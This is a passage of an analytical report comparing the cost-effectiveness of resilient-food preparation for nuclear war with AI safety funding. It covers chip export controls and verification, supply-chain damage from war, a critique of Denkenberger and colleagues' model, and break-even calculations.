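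Smuggling weakens export controls on AI chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

Location checks could show where a chip went after its sale. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a built-in secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply could mean either that the chip is far away or that the network is busy.

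Chaver credits the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, with first promoting this idea in public. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan later mentioned it, and Nvidia developed it as a feature. When Nvidia's work became public in December 2025, the feature was optional software, which a smuggler would not install. The Chip Security Act, which US senators introduced in May 2025, would have made location checks compulsory for exported AI chips.

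Other features would let outsiders check what a chip is doing. With confidential computing, a chip keeps its data encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it, and it can sign a statement about which software it is running. Confidential computing also makes model weights harder to steal. Nvidia has sold chips with these functions since 2023, but RAND judged in 2024 that the technology was not ready for protecting weights in production. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing should be the next step.

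In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for treaty inspectors to check how chips have been used, so that they need not rely on a statement about software. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are training. A developer would later show inspectors its training records, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. A country could then prove that it had not secretly trained a forbidden model, without publishing its models. No country yet uses such a system to enforce an agreement. Chaver lists secure verification of computing among the neglected problems that most need engineers.

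### How a war would damage the supply chain

Several plants crucial to AI hardware are close to likely targets. ASML's headquarters and main factory are about 35 kilometres from Volkel, a Dutch air base where experts widely believe the United States stores nuclear bombs. Samsung's largest chip complex is in Pyeongtaek, the South Korean city that also hosts the largest American military base overseas. TSMC's main plants are on Taiwan's west coast, facing China. The biggest US concentration of data centres is in northern Virginia, just outside Washington, though many of the newest AI sites are far away.

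A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not hit the chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea, but it could still disrupt them. Both places import most of their grain, and Xia and colleagues expect a nuclear winter to cut harvests sharply in many grain-exporting countries. A chip factory needs thousands of skilled workers and a constant supply of chemicals, electricity and spare parts. Food plans that kept those workers fed and ports open would protect the supply chain that hardware policy depends on.

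A war over Taiwan could stop most production of advanced chips even if no bomb hit a factory. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores only enough natural gas for a couple of weeks. ASML and TSMC can also reportedly remotely disable the EUV machines there if China invades. American and Chinese laboratories might survive such a war with the chips they already had.

A war between NATO and Russia could destroy ASML and many of its suppliers but leave the chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea standing. Those factories could keep working for a while with the machines they had, but production would shrink as parts wore out, and SMIC's older methods could become the best available.

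Existing chips would not last indefinitely. Over 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from their memory, or about nine faults per 100 chips a year. If each fault ruined a chip and the rate stayed constant, 62% of the chips would still work after five years, 39% after ten and 15% after twenty.

The real figures could be better because some faults disappear after a restart or repair, and owners could run chips more gently. If only a third of the faults were permanent, about 74% of the chips would survive ten years. But older chips may fail more often than the nearly new ones Meta used. People would also need replacement fans, power supplies and network cables, though they could take parts from broken servers.

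Rebuilding advanced chip production would take years even with most of the world's industry intact. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and needed about four and a half years to reach volume production, even though it had experienced staff from Taiwan and could buy every machine it needed. Replacing ASML would be harder. The company shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began using the technology for volume production only in 2019. A second attempt might be faster, since people would know that the method works and could study surviving machines, but without the supplier network it would probably take more than ten years. After a global collapse, people would first have to rebuild ordinary chemical and precision industries, which could take generations.

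### Scarce chips could help or defeat control

If a war ended the production of advanced chips but left several governments in working order, inspectors would have a fixed stock of chips to count. Any large group of working chips would be conspicuous because it would need a lot of electricity, which would be scarce. The governments could agree to register all the surviving chips and run them only at a few sites, and more of the unregistered chips would fail every year.

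Under these conditions, someone who had built a reliable registry or verification method before the war might have more influence than in peacetime.

A shortage of chips alone would not prevent a secret AI project. If smugglers had hidden 140,000 chips, about 54,000 would still work after ten years at Meta's failure rate, more than three times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. A government would still have to assemble them, connect them and supply the power, but an army that took over a power station might manage it.

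The war could also destroy what these controls depend on. Export controls work because the United States and its allies supply things that others can't make. If those suppliers are gone, Washington has little left to withhold, and China can sell whatever its own factories produce to anyone. Location checks need working networks and a trusted server near the chip. A chip's signature is useful only if somebody still has the list of genuine keys, which the manufacturer normally keeps.

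Some researchers propose a stricter design, in which chips stop working unless an authority regularly renews their licences. If a war destroyed that authority, these chips would shut down everywhere. That might delay a dangerous project, but it would also switch off computers that survivors wanted for weather forecasts or safety research. Chips without the feature, possibly including most Chinese ones, would keep working.

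The table compares how much of today's work might remain usable in four situations. The percentages are guesses, and the last row weights the three kinds of hardware work equally.

| Usable share of today's work | India and Pakistan fight, AI countries not bombed | War over Taiwan, laboratories survive | US and Britain devastated, delay of ten years | Collapse lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
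| Weight security | 85% | 70% | 15% | 0% |
| Export controls | 80% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| Location checks | 90% | 60% | 15% | 0% |
| On-chip verification | 90% | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| **Average for hardware work** | **87%** | **57%** | **20%** | **0%** |

On-chip verification does best after a devastating war because its features are built into the surviving chips, and any government with the right keys could use them. After a century, the chips would no longer work and the model weights would be obsolete. A few published designs might still save time, but too little to show in the table.

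As with technical research and governance, *s* can differ a lot from the usable share. After a war that left 20% of the hardware work usable, *s* would be 1 if each remaining piece mattered five times as much because chips were scarce. It would be close to zero if the country with the only working factories refused all inspections. The second outcome seems more likely after a war between NATO and Russia, because China would have little reason to accept checks on its chips from countries that could offer nothing in return. After a war over Taiwan, the United States and China might both have chips and laboratories and fear each other's next move, so each would gain something from verification.

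Hardware specialists could raise *s* with few resources by preparing for such a case. Manufacturers could give several governments, including neutral ones, copies of the public keys that identify their chips. Engineers could build location checks that work with any trusted server, so that inspectors wouldn't depend on one company's computers in California. They could also write instructions for manually checking a data centre by measuring its power use and counting its chips.

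## Published models that rank resilient foods above AI safety

The estimates so far for food work and AI work are hard to compare because they come from different people using different methods. Denkenberger and colleagues compared both in one model in 2022 and ranked resilient foods well above AI safety research. Their paper is the most detailed published case against Grilo's ranking. Three of the four authors disclosed ties to ALLFED, which could receive some of the money they recommend spending.

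### The food half of the model

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for every uncertain input from a chosen range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is, if the ranges and the formula are right.

The food half of the model uses a simple formula:

**benefit per dollar = yearly chance × years of protection × share of future value lost × share of that loss averted ÷ cost**

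The model applies the formula to a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and to any event that suddenly cuts world food production by about 10%, such as a smaller nuclear war, an eruption like Tambora's or extreme weather on several continents. It then deducts a small amount for moral hazard and adds the two benefits.

Sandberg chose all the food inputs for one version of the model. For the other, Denkenberger chose some inputs and took the rest from a survey that ALLFED sent to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes. Eight answered. Four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED, and two co-wrote the study.

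Survey respondents estimated how much of humanity's long-run potential each catastrophe would destroy, how much of that loss ALLFED's work had already averted, and how much more of it $100 million would avert. The table shows the average estimates.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of planning, research and development | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years the work stays useful | 20 | about 75 |
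| Yearly chance of a full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Yearly chance of a 10% food shortfall | 3% | 0.9% |
| Future value lost in the war | 42% | 7% |
| Future value lost in the shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of the war loss averted | about 30% | 20–25% |
| Share of the shortfall loss averted | 30% | 30% |

The cost and the 20 years come from Denkenberger and Pearce's 2016 paper. The war risk in the survey version starts from a 2013 study of how false alarms could lead one side to launch its missiles. That study's range corresponds to an average risk of about 2% a year. Denkenberger and colleagues then counted the 47 years since 1975 without such a war as evidence that the risk is lower:

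**0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 30.19) = 2.0% before, 0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 30.19 + 47) = 0.8% after**

The values 0.61 and 30.19 set the starting estimate, which is roughly equivalent to having seen 0.61 wars in 31 years. The average for the whole period falls to 0.6% because the model lowers its estimate with each further year of peace. This version leaves out wars started on purpose and wars involving China, so the true risk could be higher.

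The two versions agree about the risk of war and about how much of the damage food work could avert, but they disagree about how bad the catastrophes would be. On average, the survey respondents thought a 10% shortfall would destroy over 400 times as much future value as Sandberg did. They also thought that ALLFED, which had spent under $1 million, had already reduced the long-term damage a nuclear war would do by 4%, while Sandberg put the reduction at 0.4%. The reduction would come from officials finding ALLFED's papers during a catastrophe or hearing from someone who knew about them. That could happen, but 4% is a lot for a small charity whose work few officials had heard of.

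### The AI half of the model

Denkenberger and colleagues adapted the AI half from a model by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, which used earlier work by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much future value AI puts at risk. One method multiplies a 16% total existential risk over the next 100 years by the 26% of it that comes from AI, which gives about 4%. The other is a direct guess of 8%. The first method gets two-thirds of the weight, so the result is about 5.4%.
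2. Suppose that 500 people work on AI safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling the total work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. The first extra researcher does about 1.4 times as much as the average of the 500 extra ones, because returns diminish.
3. Multiply by 2.3, because one new researcher draws others into the field.
4. Divide by $6 million, the cost of a researcher's whole career.

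Multiplying the averages gives

**5.4% × 3% ÷ 500 × 1.4 × 2.3 ÷ $6 million = about 1.7 millionths of future value per million dollars**

This is within the range of 0.3 to 14 millionths that other published guesses imply, so the model doesn't rank resilient foods above AI safety because of an assumption that AI safety research is unusually ineffective.

The model compares resilient foods with the next dollar of AI safety funding after the first $3 billion, which is the cost of 500 careers at $6 million each. Denkenberger and colleagues argued that $3 billion was a cautious figure because donors had already pledged over $1 billion to AI safety research. But one of their three sources for those pledges is a news report about Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which was not a donation to safety research.

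### The results

According to the published abstract, confidence that the 100 millionth dollar spent on resilient foods does more good than a dollar spent on AI safety is 84% in the survey version of the model. For the next dollar spent on resilient foods in 2022, it is 98% (Denkenberger and colleagues). The full results also include how many times as much good a dollar of food work does, on average, as a dollar of AI safety work.

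| Dollar spent on resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 millionth | 6 times, 84% | 4 times, 93% |
| Average of the first $100 million | 20 times, 92% | 10 times, 97% |
| The next one in 2022 | 400 times, 98% | 100 times, 99% |

The percentages in the July 2021 preprint were slightly higher, at 86% and 99% in the survey version and 95% and 99% in Sandberg's (Denkenberger and colleagues).

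The very high figures for the next dollar come mostly from the model's assumption that each doubling of total spending brings the same benefit, which makes the value of one more dollar inversely proportional to the total already spent. After the first $1 million, the next dollar does 80 times as much good as the 80 millionth. Denkenberger and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to cheap first steps, such as preparing to tell the right people about resilient foods through the media in a catastrophe. National leaders who knew about these foods could start producing them even without more research.

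The ratios in the table don't fit the rest of the paper well. Multiplying the survey version's averages gives a benefit of 3.9% of future value for $80 million, or about 480 millionths per million dollars. That is roughly 280 times the AI figure, but the table lists a ratio of 20. The ranges that Denkenberger and colleagues print for the two kinds of work also imply a typical ratio of about 140. Multiplying averages only approximates a simulation, but the gap is large, and Denkenberger and colleagues don't explain it. If the ranges are right, the published ratios understate food's advantage on the chosen inputs.

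### Which inputs drive the ranking

In the survey version, the result depends most on how much future value a 10% food shortfall destroys. Preventing or easing such shortfalls accounts for just over half the benefit of food work, and most of the examples of such shortfalls aren't sunlight-blocking catastrophes. In Sandberg's version, 10% shortfalls account for about 1% of the benefit, and the result depends most on the yearly chance of nuclear war.

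The two versions produce the same ranking for different reasons. In the survey version, resilient foods rank higher because the catastrophes destroy so much. In Sandberg's version, the catastrophes destroy much less, but resilient food work costs half as much and protects people for almost four times as long.

Someone could reasonably accept the more sceptical half of each version. Using Sandberg's two losses in the survey version, with everything else unchanged, cuts the benefit of food work by a factor of about 15. On the published ratios, the 100 millionth dollar spent on food work would then do 0.4 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety, down from 6 times. On the higher ratios that the averages imply, it would still do about 4 times as much good.

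Denkenberger and colleagues tested the result by setting inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges. They called it robust because AI safety came out ahead only when they changed three inputs at once in the survey version, or five in Sandberg's. However, they ran this test only for the next dollar, where food starts with a lead of 400 or 100 times. For the 100 millionth dollar, the lead is 6 or 4 times, which is much easier to overturn. For example, changing only how long the work protects people, from 20 years to three, removes the survey version's published lead.

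### What the reviewers criticised

The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research outside the usual journals, chose this study for its first evaluation and released the results in 2023. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, gave it 40 out of 100 overall. Anca Hanea, who works on probability and expert judgement at the University of Melbourne, gave it 80. The political scientist Scott Janzwood gave it 65 and mentioned that Sandberg was a friend and former colleague. All three rated the topic's importance at 80 or more.

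Bates objected most strongly to comparing resilient foods with AI safety instead of with doing nothing. A mediocre case for food could look excellent beside a poor case for AI safety, and if both did harm, the comparison might not reveal it. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that they had chosen AI safety because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk. They wanted to attract more money to resilient foods without taking it from AI safety.

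They also estimated, in absolute terms, that $1 billion spent as cost-effectively as the food programme would raise future value by 500 basis points, about 10,000 times what the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected from its last billion dollars. This partly answers the objection, but the estimate relies on the same inputs, and the model leaves out possible harm from both kinds of work.

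Bates also doubted that the first dollars could be so valuable, because money spent on inventing a food brings no benefit until the invention is complete, and then brings all of it at once. Denkenberger and colleagues answered that the programme has separate parts, and that planning and early research are cheap and raise the chance of success even without the rest. Their argument is better, because a government could use a plan for seaweed farming even if nobody finished a sugar factory. But a plan being useful by itself doesn't show that returns follow the curve they assumed, and they didn't test any other.

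The survey drew the harshest criticism of any part of the methods. It received only eight answers, and Bates suggested rerunning the analysis without the authors and others connected to ALLFED. Denkenberger and colleagues did not respond to this suggestion, although they acknowledge in their paper that these respondents probably overestimate both the damage from a war and the value of food work. Bates added that Sandberg's version is in effect another survey, of one person who may have known the first results. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that nobody had shown him the other version's inputs, but accepted that people in such a small field might all have anchored on the same few early publications.

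Bates also found it absurd on its face that about $86 million of research could avert such a large share of the damage from a full-scale nuclear war. The sum seems to cover neither spreading the knowledge nor supplying the raw materials, and the model appears to assume that food distribution survives. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that the figure covers only work done before the catastrophe. They agreed that it was probably too low and said they had since raised their estimate. This concession matters because doubling the cost would halve the average benefit per dollar.

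Bates also thought that an economics journal would reject a study that looked so far ahead without considering a discount rate, which reduces the value of later costs and benefits. Denkenberger and colleagues called this an important topic for future work. Discounting matters less to longtermists, who usually don't value people less for living later, though they might still discount a benefit because something else could destroy it first.

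In a 10% shortfall, resilient foods help poor people only if they cost less than ordinary food at crisis prices. If they do, companies could make large profits by selling them, and might develop them without charitable funding. Denkenberger and colleagues did not answer this point, though they had argued in the paper that existing producers of gas-fed protein and wood sugar don't plan for global catastrophes. Companies may ignore a market that appears once in a century, but the model includes no chance that they will enter it.

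Hanea asked whether the food and AI halves of the model were independent, and why nobody had tested other structures. Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that the two risks interact in many ways. A war could destroy chip factories or push armies to use autonomous weapons, and AI in nuclear command systems could change the risk of war. They said modelling this properly was beyond the paper's scope, but the omission is serious for the question of how AI turns out after a catastrophe. The survey asked respondents to consider whether a war would put worse values into AI, but the model doesn't represent how that would happen or how much of today's AI work would survive.

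Janzwood worried that policymakers would misread "84%" as an experimental result and suggested adding words such as "high confidence". He was relaxed about the authors' ties to ALLFED, because the people who analyse a neglected topic in depth are often those who work on it. That is true, but it makes the lack of a survey that excluded ALLFED's own people more regrettable, since one would have been easy to run.

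### What a confidence of 84% leaves out

The 84% is roughly the share of simulated cases in which food beat AI safety. It reflects uncertainty about the inputs only within the ranges that the authors or respondents supplied. The simulation includes no cases in which the formula is wrong, the respondents share a bias, or transformative AI arrives and ends the need for food plans. Denkenberger and colleagues say that such errors are probably larger than the uncertainty inside the model.

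Suppose you think there is a probability *c* that the model is broadly right, and that food wins with probability *q* if it isn't. Your confidence in food should then be

**0.84*c* + *q*(1 − *c*)**

If *c* and *q* are both 50%, the result is 67%. If you think the mistakes mostly favour food and lower *q* to 20%, the result is 52%. Replacing the 84% with 98%, the model's figure for the next dollar, adds only seven percentage points in either case.

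An option can be more likely to do better and still have a lower expected benefit, if it is slightly better in most cases and much worse in the rest. Here the averages favour food too, but one extreme answer among eight can change an average a great deal.

### Related models

An earlier version of the model shows how sensitive the result is to the survey. For *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, a 2018 forum post, Denkenberger asked 31 researchers and used seven answers, including his own. The average estimated loss from a full-scale nuclear war was 17%, compared with 42% in the 2022 paper. Adding one respondent who answered 100% would have raised the average only to about 27%, so the respondents, their answers or the method must also have changed. Confidence for the 100 millionth dollar was about 60% in 2018 and about 80% in Sandberg's version.

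One commenter on that post argued that its range for the annual risk of war, which went up to 7%, was hard to believe after more than 70 years without a nuclear war between the great powers. The 2022 version addressed this by counting those years as evidence about the risk. It still gave resilient foods a higher chance of ranking above AI safety than the 2018 version had.

The same group also compared AI safety with preparing for a loss of electricity in *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, circulated as a manuscript in 2019 and published in 2021. A solar storm, a cyberattack or nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could cut off electricity across whole continents. People could prepare by setting up a network of shortwave radios and planning how to farm and move food without industry. The group was about 99% confident that the next dollar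 spent on this work would do more good than one spent on AI safety.

For the 30 millionth dollar, their confidence was 88% in a version based partly on a poll at an effective altruism conference, but only 50% in Sandberg's version. They also accept that a loss of industry could delay AI until the bad values caused by that loss had faded. The study has the same four authors as the food paper and uses nearly the same AI model, so it isn't an independent check.

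Grilo built his country model partly to replace the survey's direct guesses about lost future value. In the discussion of *Speedrun: Demonstrate the ability to rapidly scale food production in the case of nuclear winter* (2023), he estimated that preventing all food shocks from sunlight-blocking catastrophes between 2024 and 2100 would raise future value by 0.38% (range −0.74% to 2%). The averages in the survey version imply that one $80 million programme would add 1.5% in 20 years by reducing the damage from nuclear war alone. The results differ mostly because Grilo expects far less long-term damage from a famine. His model also has serious problems, and it isn't a fully independent check because he was an ALLFED contractor.

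No outside group seems to have published a model that directly compares resilient foods with AI safety, not even Rethink Priorities or the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which both estimate how much good different causes do. The ranking in favour of food therefore comes from one family of models that share authors, respondents and an AI submodel.

### Inputs that have aged

The paper, published on 23 February 2022, used GPT-3 as its example of increasingly general AI. Denkenberger and colleagues recognised that food work would lose its value once artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, because AI would either destroy humanity or give it far better technology. But neither version of the model includes a date when AGI would arrive, and if AI makes food plans unnecessary in six years, most of the benefit in both versions disappears. AI safety researchers would also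 have less time to work, but the cost of their work would fall along with its benefit because their salaries would stop too.

The model's figures for AI safety are also old, and some corrections would favour food and others AI safety. Its estimate of $10 million a year for the whole field comes from a source published in 2017. Its projection is 500 researchers by the time dangerous AI arrives, whereas NunoSempere allows for up to 10,000 people in the field. One more researcher does less in a larger field, which favours food. But the model's figure for the loss from AI is only about 5%, while Samotsvety's forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25%. Using their figure would make AI safety research roughly five times as valuable.

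The paper appeared the day before Russia invaded Ukraine, so its estimates of nuclear risk don't reflect the war or the threats that came with it. Even so, its yearly risk of 0.5–0.6% is four to five times Grilo's later estimate of 0.13% for a large nuclear war. The model also has no input for soot. The paper predicts that a full-scale war would block the sun for 5 to 10 years, but anyone who accepts Reisner's low soot estimates would expect much less famine for food work to prevent.

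The figures for the next dollar are also out of date, because they are based on total spending of less than $1 million on resilient foods. ALLFED alone had a budget of about $1.6 million a year by 2025. If total spending has reached $8 million, the next dollar is worth about an eighth of what it was in 2022 under the model's assumption about diminishing returns.

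## A worked comparison and the values at which the ranking flips

Grilo and Denkenberger disagree about nearly every quantity in the formula, but only some of those disagreements can change the ranking. The comparison below is this report's own illustration. It combines published estimates with one assumption about AI work to find the values at which the two kinds of work do equally well.

### A million dollars of each

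With Grilo's blended risk and a six-year wait for transformative AI, *p* is 0.77%. Let the catastrophe destroy 7% of future value, which is Sandberg's estimate for a full-scale nuclear war. Let a million dollars of food work avert 0.379% of that loss, the average for Denkenberger and Pearce's $69 million programme. Then a million dollars of food work adds

**0.77% × 7% × 0.379% = about 2 millionths of future value**

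Suppose that spending $10 billion on AI work cuts the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point. Then *a* is 1 millionth per million dollars, towards the low end of the 0.3 to 14 millionths that published guesses imply for people who think the risk from AI is substantial. A catastrophe might wipe out the benefit of AI work, but even if it were certain to wipe out all of the benefit, the expected loss would be only 0.77% of *a*.

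| Inputs for food work | *p* | *D* | *f* per million dollars | Food work, in millionths | AI work, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-year wait | 0.77% | 7% | 0.379% | 2.0 | 1 |
| Six-year wait, Grilo's hundredfold reduction | 0.77% | 7% | 0.00379% | 0.02 | 1 |
| 24-year wait, larger loss | 3.05% | 24% | 0.379% | 28 | 1 |
| 24-year wait, larger loss, Grilo's reduction | 3.05% | 24% | 0.00379% | 0.28 | 1 |

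The 24% is roughly halfway between Sandberg's 7% and the 42% from the 2022 survey. Food work ranges from 50 times worse than AI work to 28 times better, so the published inputs don't settle the ranking. With Grilo's reduction, AI work comes out ahead even with the long wait and the larger loss. But *a* is just as uncertain. If it were 14, AI work would come out ahead in every row except the one where food work reaches 28.

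The biggest simplification is assuming that *D* shrinks in proportion to starvation, although food can't restore bombed cities and chip factories. If half of *D* would remain even with everyone fed, food work falls to 1 millionth in the first row and ties with AI work. Grilo's country model implies that preventing the whole famine would add 1.5% to future value. With that figure, the first row falls to 0.4 and the second to 0.004.

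If a food programme takes three years to finish, it misses half of a six-year wait for transformative AI, and the two sides tie again. But if an AI takeoff makes the last three years five times as dangerous as normal, a programme that is ready when they begin adds about 5 millionths per million dollars.

The table also leaves out the chance that AI diplomacy prevents the war. Suppose a million dollars lowered the risk of war by 0.19% of its present level. With *p* at 0.77% and *D* at 7%, that would add another one-millionth to the AI side, again enough for a tie.

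Using one average catastrophe probably overstates the value of food work, which may achieve little in the worst wars. In Grilo's distribution, half of large nuclear wars kill less than 2.2% of the world's people through the cooling they cause, but one in ten kills more than 11.9% and one in a hundred more than 26.4%. If the worst wars account for most of the damage to the long-term future, the table's figures for food work are too high.

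### Where the ranking flips

In the six-year comparison, food work leads by a factor of two, so halving any one of its inputs removes the lead.

| Input | Value used | Value at which the two tie | What the tie would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.77% | 0.38% | Transformative AI is about three years away instead of six |
| *D* | 7% | 3.4% | The catastrophe does half as much long-term damage |
| *f* | 0.379% | 0.19% | The full $69 million programme averts 13% of the damage instead of 26% |
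| *a* | 1 millionth | 2 millionths | One percentage point of risk costs $4.9 billion to remove instead of $10 billion |
| *s* | Any | None | The surviving share can't change the overall ranking |

These changes are small compared with the uncertainty. Nobody knows the long-term damage from a nuclear war to within a factor of two, and reasonable people disagree by much more than that about when transformative AI will arrive.

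If you give Denkenberger and Pearce's estimate of effectiveness and Grilo's a 50% chance each of being right, food work's expected value is 1.03 millionths, almost exactly the same as AI work's. Grilo's lower estimate adds almost nothing to this average, so the ranking depends on the probability you give Denkenberger and Pearce's. Food work ranks higher if that probability is above about 49%.

But the comparison should then use an average for AI work too, such as NunoSempere's mean of 14 millionths rather than his median of 3.7 millionths. Comparing food's average with AI's median would unfairly favour food.

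### The ranking given a catastrophe

If the catastrophe is certain to happen, AI work does more only if *sa* > *Df*. This condition is much harder to meet because the food term is no longer multiplied by a small *p*. A civil-defence agency faces something like this comparison, since its job is to prepare for disasters, but a donor who wants to do the most good overall does not.

In the six-year comparison, *Df* is 265 millionths per million dollars. AI work adds at most about 1 millionth, so *Df* is more than 200 times as large. The table shows how cheaply AI work would have to remove one percentage point of risk to match it. The 39% comes from the rough estimate of how much technical safety research would be usable after a ten-year delay.

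| Inputs for food work | Food work given a catastrophe, in millionths | Cost per percentage point for a tie, if all AI work survives | The same, if 39% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* of 7% | 265 | $38 million | $15 million |
| *D* of 7%, Grilo's reduction | 2.7 | $3.8 billion | $1.5 billion |
| *D* of 24% | 910 | $11 million | $4 million |
| Grilo's 1.5% for the whole famine, and his reduction | 0.55 | $18 billion | $7 billion |

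With a *D* of 7% and Grilo's reduction, AI work is 50 times better overall, but food work is more than twice as good given a catastrophe, even if all the AI work survives.

Given a catastrophe, AI work wins only on the inputs most favourable to Grilo, and only if enough of its benefit survives. At $10 billion per percentage point, more than 55% must survive. Technical research might exceed that after a short pause, when perhaps 83% would be usable, and so might governance, at 70%. If the war devastated the United States and Britain, the guesses were 39% for technical research and 20% for governance and hardware, so food work would probably win unless each surviving piece became much more valuable.

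Grilo's claim is much easier to defend as advice about how to spend the next dollar than as a claim about a world in which the catastrophe has happened. Someone who wants to help only in that world has good reason to prefer food work, unless they share both his low estimate of famine's long-term effects and his doubts about food planning.

### Studies that could change the ranking

The inputs below are in order of how much the published estimates could change the overall comparison. Soot is hard to rank because the risk of famine from cooling almost disappears at Reisner's estimate.

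| Input | Range of estimates | Factor between high and low | Study that could narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of AI work (*a*) | 0.02 to 14 millionths | 700 | Following up funded and rejected grant applications |
| Share of the famine that food work prevents | 0.0038% to 0.38% per million dollars | 100 | Pilot food plants |
| Soot, through *p* | Near 0 to 0.47% a year | Very large | City-fire experiments |
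| Future value saved if nobody starves | 1.5% to 42% | 28 | Expert surveys and war games |
| Years until transformative AI, through *p* | 3 to 24 | 8 | Forecasts of AI's effects on the world, not only its test scores |
| Surviving share (*s*) | 0 to 1.2 | About 1.01 | War games |

Nobody can observe a small change in existential risk, but funders could measure some of the steps towards it. They could compare projects that just missed getting a grant with projects that just got one, and check after two years whether the research happened anyway, whether an AI company used it, and whether other people confirmed the results. One possible source of data is the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction from people. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list of funders, reports that the fund gave $132,000 to eight of more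 than 100 applicants in its first round. Eight grants are too few to learn much from, but several funders could pool their records. They would then learn how much research a grant adds, which Hazem could only guess, though they would still have to guess how much risk that research removes.

A pilot plant would test the most disputed input on the food side. A company could convert part of a paper mill to make sugar, and record how many months it took, what broke, which parts were hard to buy, and whether the sugar was safe to eat. The test should begin without warning and rely only on the written plan, as a government would have to in a crisis. If conversion took too long to help most of the hungry, Grilo's reduction would look about right.

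Suppose a funder has $50 million and thinks Denkenberger and Pearce's estimate and Grilo's are equally likely. On the six-year inputs, a test that settled which was right would let the funder choose confidently between food work and AI work, and would raise the expected benefit per dollar by almost half. Such a test would be worth up to about $16 million. A real test would be worth less because it wouldn't settle the question completely. But a pilot plant would also develop the technology, so the money would do some good even if the result didn't change anyone's mind.

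The value of the test depends on what the funder believes about *D*. A funder who accepts Grilo's 1.5% and a six-year wait would choose AI work whatever the result of the mill test, because even Denkenberger and Pearce's effectiveness estimate gives food work only 0.4 millionths. That funder would do better to spend the money on a different question first.

Researchers could burn full-size rooms with modern furniture, plastics, wiring and insulation, and measure the soot from each kilogram of fuel. Differences in that figure are the main source of the gap between Toon's and Reisner's results. If the fires made as little soot as Reisner's results imply, the case for food work would have to rest on volcanoes, trade breakdown and other crop failures. If the measurements supported Toon, *p* over six years would be about 2.8%. The experiments would narrow the range but not settle the dispute,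 because a room fire doesn't reproduce a firestorm, where air is short and rubble covers some of the fuel.

A new expert survey would be the cheapest study in the table and could come first. The 2022 survey asked about the total damage from a catastrophe. The new one should recruit historians, political scientists and AI researchers with no stake in the answer. It would describe two wars with the same bombs and the same destroyed cities, but with famine in one and enough food in the other. The difference between the answers would be the part of *D* that food could prevent. The survey should also ask how hunger would change who builds AI. Experts have no track record on this question, so a large survey could just be a precise average of poor guesses. But if most of them thought that famine added little to the damage from the bombs, their answers would seriously weaken Denkenberger's case.

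War games could test the mechanism that Denkenberger relies on. Players would represent governments after a nuclear war, with shrinking food stocks and a few surviving AI laboratories. In half of the games, the governments would have a credible plan for resilient food. Organisers could see whether the plan led to fewer export bans, less fighting and more agreements on AI. They could also roughly check *s* by leaving a safety manual or a draft treaty in the surviving laboratories and seeing whether anyone used it. Players who face no real hunger won't behave exactly like frightened leaders, but if a food plan made no difference in 30 games, it would be harder to believe that it would reassure real governments.

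### How crowded the fields are

A lot of money has gone into AI safety since Grilo wrote his post. The 13 funders that Manifund lists gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of these figures are Manifund's best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. More than half of the 2026 total is $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has allocated to catastrophic risks in general. Even after generous corrections, the total is hundreds of times ALLFED's $1.6 million budget before its cuts. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, more than twice what Denkenberger and Pearce's whole food programme would cost.

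The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which used to be one of ALLFED's main funders, increased its total funding from $35 million in 2025 to $64 million in 2026. Most of its grants go towards reducing existential risk from AI. It also ran smaller rounds in 2026 for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, but none for food.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which Grilo used as his point of comparison, announced in August 2026 that it was closing. It planned to spend about $2.8 million on existing applicants and other longtermist projects. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects to give $4 million this year. Grilo's comparison now has to be with whichever AI grant would still go unfunded now that the field has much more money.

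More money should lower *a*, and Hazem's assumption about doublings suggests by how much. With a 25% risk, half of it permanent, an *a* of 1 millionth corresponds to a field that has already spent about $9 billion. 80,000 Hours reports in a 2026 review of management careers that some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the coming years. Another $20 billion would reduce *a* to about 0.3 millionths, and food work's lead in the six-year comparison would grow from twofold to more than sixfold.

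But that money may not arrive. The Next Web points out that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate grants all depend on the same few companies. A fall in AI share prices would make the field less crowded and each remaining dollar more valuable.

The difference in staff is smaller but still large.

| Field | People working on it | What a newcomer usually needs |
|---|---|---|
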